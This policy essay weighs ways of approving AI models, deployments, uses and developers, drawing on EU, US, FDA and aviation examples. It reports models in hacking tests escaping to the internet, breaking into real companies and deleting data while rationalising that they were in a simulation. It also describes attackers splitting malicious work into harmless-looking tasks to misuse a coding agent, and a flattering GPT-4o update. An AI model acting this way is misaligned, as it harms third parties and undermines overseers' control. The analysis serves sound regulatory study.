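Elsewhere, developers mostly set the conditions of release themselves. One method is to release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it watched for misuse. Developers now more often release a model to staff first, then to outside testers, then to some customers, and then to everyone. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

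A developer can also release a model only to vetted users. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a programme for organisations that would use its model to find and repair software flaws. A company representative told members of the European Parliament that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The representative also expected competitors to have models with similar abilities within months, so the benefit of such a programme depends on how quickly participants repair the flaws they find.

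Vetting can also keep out the people who should check the model. The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators have had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

Most large developers also have safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and commit the developer to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Pistillo quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could not do this, but that models with very good supporting software might be close. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same ability.

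*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a condition on one kind of access. When Anthropic tests an unreleased model, it normally removes the safeguards against hacking to measure what the model can do without them. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before they may run a model without these safeguards. This fully counts as approving a deployment, since the approval covers a stated model, partner and set of conditions.

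No outside body approves any of these decisions. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and signatories of the EU's code of practice promise to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable. In both cases the developer still makes the first judgement on whether a model may be released.

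### Break-ins before release

Anthropic introduced its requirements for partners after models had caused harm in tests, when there was not yet a release to approve. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

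All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
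| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used one to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application | Stopped once it recognised that the system was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not analysed this case in the same depth |

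The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

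It also concluded that the models had stuck to the task they were given, hadn't tried to hide what they did, and would be unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. This is only partly reassuring, because in a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The evaluation group METR is investigating independently.

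These findings are a problem for several kinds of approval. Anthropic's checks on the models had not revealed misalignment this serious. A reviewer who approved uses would have seen a hacking exercise in a sealed simulation and had no reason to object. A reviewer of the public product would have found working safeguards, since the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic analysed in depth. The harm came from running the models elsewhere, without those filters, to test how dangerous they were. A law that requires more testing before release will create more opportunities for this kind of harm unless it also covers how the tests are run.

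Other developers had similar incidents. In May, Google's Gemini models reached the open internet during a test and broke into three companies' servers, Kerns (2026) reported in September in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's exercises, supplied the test, which was apparently set up wrongly. The models reportedly took no data. Google said it had informed the companies and changed its procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

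On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own exercises. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a test

Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI incident, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". It is unclear whether European law required the company to do more.

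Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts two kinds of research. The first exemption covers systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to the Act's explanatory passages, legislators wanted to protect the freedom of science and avoid burdening unfinished products.

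Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the exemption plainly covers the incidents. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had gone into service because it escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official took a different view, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

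The Commission made a broader argument to MLex (2026), that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks legislators will have to amend the Act if the exemption covers escaped models.

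Scannell has the better textual argument about the escape itself, because a company doesn't supply a product to anyone by losing control of it. The carve-out for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data. The Commission has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the escape. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, which Pistillo notes includes development before the model reaches the market. If a developer later sells the model in Europe, the Commission can ask whether the developer tested it carelessly. This argument would cover Opus 4.7, but not a research model that never leaves the company.

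The Commission has moved slowly but steadily. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

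On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

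### Counting internal use as a deployment

Besides testing a model, a developer may use it as an in-house assistant for months before any customer sees it. The assistant may work on the developer's own code and have wide access to its systems. Lagodinsky argues that the risk begins when the technology becomes available, and that a public launch is too late to start worrying about it. Several people have therefore proposed that the law treat internal use as a deployment in its own right.

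Pistillo thinks the EU AI Act may already cover internal deployment, since supplying a system for one's own use in the Union counts as putting it into service. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because the Act refers to putting systems into service but only to placing such models on the market. Pistillo replies that staff rarely use a bare model and instead use a system built around it. Under a recital of the Act, when a company puts its own model into a system and that system goes into service, the model also counts as placed on the market.

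On this reading, the in-house assistant would be covered if staff in the developer's Paris office used it. A system that only the San Francisco office used might not be covered, unless its output went to Europe. Testing before internal use would stay exempt, so even this broad reading wouldn't by itself cover a badly run hacking exercise.

American law has begun to deal with internal use. SB 53 already requires summaries of its risks, and the draft SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before internal release. The strictest version would require a developer to get a permit before giving a new model to its own staff.

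The obvious objection is that this would slow research. A developer may produce hundreds of versions of a model in a year, and many last only a few days. If a regulator needed even two weeks for each, most would be obsolete before anyone could use them. Safety work would also suffer, because researchers need models without safeguards to learn what those models can do. The harm so far has also been limited. Anthropic's most serious incidents involved several hundred rows of data in one case and 15 infected systems in another.

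This is a good argument against requiring a permit for each model. California's permits for testing self-driving cars suggest another design. A car company needs one before it has anything to sell, but doesn't reapply each time an engineer changes the software, because the permit covers a testing programme under set conditions. Governments regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens similarly, checking the containment and the staff instead of each experiment. A permit for an AI developer could cover a test environment, with conditions on network access, live monitoring and who may switch off the safeguards. The developer could then run any number of models in it.

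The delay would be modest, because developers now say they should have done much of the work anyway. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an inspector could have found the connection by trying to open a web page from a test machine. An inspection would have helped less with OpenAI's models, which got out through a flaw nobody knew about. For cases like that, the permit would also need to require live monitoring and quick reporting. It would have to bind government testers too, given what happened in Britain.

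The objection is stronger for the in-house assistant, since it exists to work on the company's systems and can't be cut off from them. The use that worries people most is AI that designs and trains its own successors, because humans could lose the ability to understand or check the results. Requiring a permit for this use might slow research considerably, which is part of what some supporters want. Anthropic favours coordinated pacing of AI development so that safety research can keep up. A permit in one country would slow only the developers there, which is why Anthropic wants any such arrangement to be verifiable. For everyday internal use, a regulator could reasonably start with reports and incident notices, and require permission only before a developer lets AI run large parts of its research without close human review.

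## Supervising the developer and passing evidence down the supply chain

A permit for a test environment depends mostly on how the company works, including who may switch off the safeguards and how quickly staff report an escape. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate advanced AI mainly by supervising companies on practices like these. The FDA has been considering another way to avoid choosing between models, deployments and uses. It would keep checks at several levels and pass evidence from one to the next.

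### A threshold for companies

The sample legal wording that Ball and Ramakrishnan published in 2025 would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and a legislature could count spending on computing alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were then working at the frontier.

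A covered company's duties would apply to its activities as a whole. A mild law would make it report regularly on whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. A stricter law could make it appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse any of these, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Their proposal is therefore compatible with an approval regime but doesn't require one.

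One reason to base the trigger on spending is that training compute is harder to count than it looks. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed halfway and had to restart. Spending is ambiguous too, since a company like Google would have to decide which salaries count as AI research. But a company that spends $10 billion a year would exceed the threshold however it did the accounting.

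With regular reports, a regulator also doesn't have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer that adjusts and recombines its models every few weeks would describe what had changed, whatever it called the results. A regulator that wants to approve releases still has to decide, because it must say which versions its permission covers.

### What rules on models and uses leave out

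Some dangerous failures at a developer have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. A regulator that examined only models might find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

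Models can also be riskier in combination than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. An assessor might reasonably approve each one, but an employee then connects them. A hundred copies of a small model working as a team could also be more dangerous than one large model, although the small model falls below any compute threshold.

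They object to rules on uses mainly because some dangers arise during training, before the model has any users. If a model has learned to deceive people, an employer who buys an applicant ranker built on it can't be expected to notice, and may be one of the people it deceives. Use-based rules can also burden far more companies. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. It defined "decision" so loosely that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is more a problem with one definition than with use-based rules in general. The EU AI Act, for example, has exemptions for software that plays a minor part in a decision.

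The break-ins of 2026 support the case for supervising companies, because the harm came from how developers ran their tests, which a rule about procedures could cover. An outside partner had built Anthropic's exercises, and such a partner would probably spend far less than $1 billion, so the law would have to make the developer responsible for its contractors.

### Whether an AI developer is like a bank

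Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference between banking and drug regulation to what can go wrong after a sale. A bank serves its customers continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions seldom make it more dangerous. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users depends every day on the developer's monitoring and security.

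This is convincing for models that run on the developer's servers. Published weights are more like a drug, since the developer can't change the copies after release.

Bank supervision also extends beyond the company, since banks approve each model for a stated purpose and consumer protection laws apply to particular financial products. Supervision can fail, as it did in 2012 when JPMorgan adopted the faulty value-at-risk model even though it had a review group and guidance from regulators. An inspector can confirm fairly easily that a company has a procedure, but it takes much longer to find out whether the people running it can refuse approval.

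Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, also favour rules about procedures, but base their argument on the nature of the product. They compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife, which has many functions and therefore many ways to hurt someone. Regulators can't write detailed instructions for manufacturers that suit so many functions. Performance standards and liability leave companies more freedom, but somebody has to monitor the results and enforce the rules across all those uses.

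Coglianese and Crum recommend "management-based regulation", which requires a company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and show that it follows the plan. American meat processors already work under such a rule. They identify the steps at which meat could become contaminated and record how they control each one, and government inspectors check the plans and records. Coglianese and Crum would ask this of organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, which makes their proposal broader than one with a $1 billion threshold. They also want routines for telling users about known problems and for sending users' reports back.

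### Small firms, borrowed models and unchecked products

A high spending threshold spares start-ups, but a small firm can have a dangerous product. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law on the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

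Their sample wording would also exempt a company that spent $2 billion on a model that only designs proteins, because the wording covers only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A legislature could fix this by adding biological models to the definition, much as President Biden's 2023 order gave them a separate threshold.

Companies that build on other people's models are harder to cover. A firm could download a strong open model for free, spend $5 million training it to break into networks, and stay far below the threshold. If the firm belonged to a large developer, the law could treat them as one company, as banking law does with firms under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think developers that used affiliates to evade the rules would be easy to spot among so few companies, but an independent firm would fall below the threshold without evading anything.

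Supervising the developer also wouldn't show whether a particular product works. Inspectors could spend a year at the company behind the insulin coach's model and be impressed, without learning whether the coach confuses "fifteen" with "fifty". Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise, since they designed their scheme for frontier risks and leave narrow systems to other rules. Supervision can give a medical reviewer a reason to trust the developer's test results, if the reviewer can see them.

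### A file that approves nothing

The maker of a medical product has to show that the whole product is safe, but may know little about the model inside it, because the model's developer has commercial reasons to keep the details secret. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests using the device master file, an arrangement FDA already has for suppliers. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that it is similar to FDA's arrangement for drug ingredients. A gel capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy the capsules, but FDA needs to know what patients will swallow.

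For a language model, the developer would send FDA a confidential file. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), it could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its results on medical tests and for different patient groups, its safeguards, and its known limitations and failures. The developer could then let the maker of an insulin coach refer to the file in its application. FDA would review the file and the application together, and any clearance would cover only the coach. If fifty products used the same model, the developer would write one file instead of answering fifty sets of questions.

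The file would be voluntary, and many developers may not provide one. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that FDA asks what would make the files useful given developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A developer earns most of its money outside medicine and may see the file mainly as a legal risk. Innolitics thinks some developers might see it as a way to attract medical customers. FDA could strengthen that motive by requesting much more testing from device makers whose model has no file.

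More awkwardly, FDA could learn of a weakness that the product's maker doesn't know about. If the file records that the model mishears numbers in noisy rooms, a reviewer can ask the maker to test the product in a noisy room. But by then the maker has finished designing the product, and the reviewer may not be allowed to explain why the test is needed. Confidential filing makes more sense for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a phrase that gets past the model's refusals. The developer could simply publish a weakness like mishearing numbers, since it is no use to an attacker.

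The file also goes out of date when the developer updates the model. FDA's list of possible contents includes a commitment to give notice of updates, but Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may rely heavily on companies to report changes. According to Covington, FDA has asked how device makers could protect themselves, for example through contracts or technical controls. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to catch a supplier that had changed its model without notice. These tests cost little to run, but they detect only changes in the behavior they cover.

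Once a maker knows about an update, someone must decide whether patients may use the new version. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA is considering options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Lenz thinks that FDA's suggestions for review before sale fit its existing processes but that its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new legal powers.

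### Three approvals for one flight

Aviation regulators have linked approvals at different levels for decades. Before an airline can carry passengers, the aircraft's design needs a type certificate, the individual aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs its own certificate.

| Approval in aviation | What the regulator checks | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | That the design meets safety rules | An assessment of the model and its standard safeguards |
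| Airworthiness certificate | That one aircraft matches the design and is in safe condition | A check that a hospital is running the version that was assessed, with the filters on |
| Airline's operating certificate | Crews, maintenance and procedures | A check of the hospital's training, supervision and plans for errors |

The middle row is needed for software even though every copy is the same, because two customers can run the same model with different instructions and filters. Somebody should check what each customer is running.

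*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how aviation regulates modifications. A company that designs fuel-saving wing tips for an existing aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to test how the wing tips affect the whole aircraft, and the certificate covers that effect as well as the new part. Minor changes face lighter rules, while a fundamental redesign may need a completely new type certificate. An insulin coach's maker that trains an adapter is in much the same position as the wing-tip company. It has to satisfy FDA about the finished product, but nobody currently requires it to check how the adapter changed the model's other behaviour.

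The airline can rely on the type certificate instead of testing the wings again, partly because safety information is still shared after approval. Manufacturers and airlines have to report serious defects, and if the regulator finds a design unsafe, it can issue an order that everyone operating that type must follow.

Even this system fails when someone withholds information. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the nose down automatically and, with the regulator's agreement, left it out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, although the design, the aircraft and the airlines all had approval.

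An aircraft type certificate also has a clearer scope than any certificate for a general-purpose model could, because every aircraft of a type is meant to fly within stated limits of weight, speed and altitude. A general-purpose model has no such single purpose, so everyone further down the supply chain would need to know how little its certificate covered.

### Duties for the companies in between

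Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by further training or by building software around it. This excludes companies that use a model as it comes. There are already too many downstream developers to supervise the way regulators supervise aircraft manufacturers. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023, and by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

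These companies can make a model more dangerous without meaning to. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. They also cite research on improvements made to models after training. Most of these raised scores on the tests used by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. But Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

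A government could oversee downstream developers, who modify other companies' models, in three ways. It could regulate them directly, which would let it act against a risky modification but would bring thousands of small firms under the rules. It could instead make the original developer vet its customers, watch how they modify the model and cut off those who break the terms. That keeps the law simple, but a developer that has published its model can't withdraw access to it, and other developers might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves. Or the government could rely on liability and voluntary guidance, which might have little effect.

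Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on the original developer, then directly regulating a few downstream developers if modified models cause enough harm. Those rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the downstream developer either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reason to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The downstream developer would then register with the authorities and show that the risk was still acceptable.

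This is a much better test than the European Commission's one-third rule, because it covers danger as well as size. Heavy use of compute would be only one warning sign, and they suggest setting the level at perhaps a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, that level would be 10^24, which is low enough to include the chemistry firm that escaped the one-third rule.

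The rule may still miss accidents. If the insulin coach's maker unknowingly weakens the safeguards, the rule applies only if the maker had reason to suspect it. A warning from the original developer that this kind of training can damage the safeguards would provide such a reason, so the rule works much better if developers are also required to give warnings.

### One weakness, from the developer to the patient

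Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. Information about those defects doesn't pass down the supply chain as easily.

Suppose a developer finds that its model mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" in one of every 200 noisy recordings. For a general chatbot this is a minor fault, because users usually notice and repeat themselves. But an insulin coach with 10,000 patients, each speaking two numbers a day in a noisy kitchen, would get about 100 numbers wrong a day.

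| Who needs to know | How the information gets lost today | What would carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The coach's maker | The developer publishes an average accuracy of 99.5%, which looks fine | A duty on the developer to report known weaknesses by type, not just average scores |
| FDA | The maker can't report what it doesn't know | A master file, if the developer submits one |
| The hospital | The maker's instructions say only that speech recognition may make mistakes | A duty on the maker to state known limits and how to work around them |
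| The patient | A nurse sets up the app in five minutes and doesn't mention it | Staff training, and an app that repeats each number and waits for a "yes" |
| The developer, after an accident | The hospital assumes the patient misspoke, or reports the coach without anyone identifying the model | A duty on the maker to report incidents to the developer as well as to FDA |

The EU AI Act already covers the evidence the developer passes to the coach's maker, and its postponed high-risk rules will cover what the maker passes to the hospital. In the United States, the exchange between the developer and the maker depends mainly on their contract. California's SB 53 doesn't cover this exchange because it is about catastrophes.

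The maker is in the best position to prevent the accident because it can easily ask the patient to confirm each number. It would probably add that step once it knew about the fault, and a careful maker would add it even if it didn't know. But a maker can't guard against every fault that a model might have, so the developer's information helps it decide which ones to address. Williams and colleagues propose that developers also recommend tests for modified models, which would help makers find faults that matter only in their own field.

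Reports back to the developer matter because other products built on the same model may have the same fault. A pharmacy's telephone line might use the model to take repeat orders, and its owner would have no reason to read reports about insulin coaches. The developer could warn both companies if it knew who they were. Under European food law, as Williams and colleagues describe, every business must be able to name the supplier of each product and the businesses it sold to, so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient to every finished product. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which products use which version of a model.

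Such a record would be easy to keep for models that run on a developer's servers, because the developer already bills its customers. It would be much harder to keep for models with published weights, which people can download without giving a name. A regulator could still require the makers of medical products and other high-risk systems to record which model they use, and could publish warnings about widely used open models.

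## Six harms tested against each kind of approval

Passing evidence between companies helps only if some reviewer would recognise the danger it shows. This section compares four possible reviewers. One examines the model, one a deployment, one a use and one the developer's procedures. We assume that each can refuse approval or attach conditions, though few real reviewers can.

### Three chances multiplied together

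A review prevents a harm only if the reviewer is shown whatever causes it (access), the tests reveal the danger (detection), and the resulting conditions stop the harm (control). Refusal counts as a condition. The chance that the review works is:

access × detection × control

Detection here means the chance that a reviewer with access finds the danger, and control means the chance that a reviewer who has found the danger prevents the harm. If access, detection and control are each 70%, the review prevents the harm only about a third of the time. If any of them is zero, the review cannot prevent the harm.

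Nobody has measured these chances for a real regime. Multiplying them is still useful because it shows where a review would fail, and a regulator can often improve that part of the review without changing what it approves.

### Unfair screening of job applicants

Many large employers use Workday's software to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after companies using its platform turned him down for more than 100 jobs, some within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The case continues on the theory of "disparate impact", which holds that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group.

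Workday has lost most of the rulings since. In June 2026 Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin also let one applicant argue that such software screens out ill people by relying on signs like medical leave. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

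More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to stop the other claims from proceeding as a class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

The two sides disagree partly about whether to judge the scoring system as a whole or each employer's use of it. Workday says each employer switches the features on, configures them and decides whom to reject, so a court could only judge the claims job by job. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge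 Lin instead treated the scoring system as a "unified policy" applied to everyone, although at that early stage the applicants only had to make a plausible case.

The best evidence on how such software goes wrong comes from another vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended those whose play resembled that of the employer's current staff. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege that its platform used pymetrics, while Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' tools.

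American regulators suspect bias when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, so the software passed. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, about 11% of the jobs failed for Black applicants. Those jobs had received a quarter of all applications from Black people. Even software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could pass a test that pooled all jobs.

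The table applies the three factors to the applicant ranker. All the numbers in it are invented.

| What the reviewer examines | Access | Detection | Control | Chance of preventing unfair screening | Weakest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: the general-purpose model inside the ranker | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | About 1% | Control |
| Deployment: the ranker as its maker offers it to employers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 17% | Detection |
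| Use: one employer's ranking of applicants for one job | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% | Access |
| Developer: the procedures of the company that trained the model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | About 1% | Detection |

A reviewer of the model might find that the model prefers certain names, but can do little about how an employer uses it. A reviewer of the use can compare a job's applicants with the people recommended for it, but many uses are never reviewed. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

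The deployment reviewer's problem is the easiest to fix. New York's guidance lets a vendor give its auditor data pooled from several employers, and the same method hid the failures at pymetrics. If testing each job separately raised detection from 0.3 to 0.7, the deployment review would work 39% of the time and do better than the use review. Before the first sale, the maker would have to run the test on past applicants whose race or age it knew. About 60% of pymetrics applicants hadn't given their race. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they received didn't include it.

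Workday says it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). A reviewer of procedures could confirm that the tests take place and still miss such harm if the tests were pooled. Even a good test of the software leaves out what recruiters do next. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore follows candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing one program.

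### A chatbot and people in crisis

In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts haven't yet ruled on these claims.

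If the allegations are true, a use reviewer would probably have missed the problem, because OpenAI never applied to offer a companion or a therapist. The EU's list of high-risk uses also leaves out companionship.

A tendency to agree with users belongs largely to the model, so the model reviewer can test for it. But single questions would be a poor test. Someone who comes to believe that their neighbours are spying on them may get a sensible answer at first and a worse one three weeks later, after hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has gone along with them.

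A deployment reviewer could test the whole product that way, with its memory, age checks and standing instructions. Testers could play a teenager who becomes steadily more desperate over a simulated month. This would be slow and expensive, but the reviewer could then impose useful conditions, such as requiring the product to pass certain conversations to a person. Control would still be imperfect, because children lie about their age and an adult can switch to another chatbot.

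A reviewer of the developer would have different evidence. From inside the company, they could ask what staff knew about users' conversations about suicide, and who could delay a product because of them. But this evidence mostly exists only after release.

### Hackers who hid their purpose

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers posed as a security company doing authorised tests and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

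A use reviewer would have been shown only "security testing", and better tests of that use wouldn't have exposed the lie.

The model reviewer would do well on access and detection but would struggle with control, because training the model to refuse obvious attacks does little against someone who never asks for one. The reviewer's only reliable option is to refuse the release, and that works only until someone else releases an equally capable model.

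A deployment reviewer can attach conditions to the service, such as proof that a customer owns a network before the agent may attack it unsupervised, or monitoring that connects small tasks from the same account. It could also hire a team to pose as the attackers and see how far they got. A state can create a convincing fake company, so the conditions would fail fairly often, but they would make attacks slower and easier to trace. Nobody can enforce them once the weights are public.

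The developer reviewer matters most once an attack has begun. Anthropic itself discovered the campaign and closed the accounts, but some victims had already lost data. An inspector could examine how long the company usually takes to notice such activity and warn the targets.

### Break-ins during testing

Reviewing the model or the use would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins into real companies' systems, because the harm came from how developers ran their tests.

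Deployment review works here only if the law counts the test environment as a deployment. If it does, all three chances are high when the problem is a stray internet connection, which an inspector can easily find and remove. They are lower when a model escapes through an unknown flaw.

A developer reviewer could also have found the problem by asking Anthropic months earlier who read its test records and how it checked the machines its partner had set up.

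### An update under the same name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. More seriously, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

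The software developer Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The product's name had stayed the same, so a customer or regulator relying on the name would have had no reason to re-examine the product.

OpenAI's usual tests of its GPT-4o update had gone well, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed "slightly off" (Roth, *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*), and OpenAI launched it anyway. The company concluded that it should test a model's behaviour as it would any other safety risk (Constellation Research, *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, 2025).

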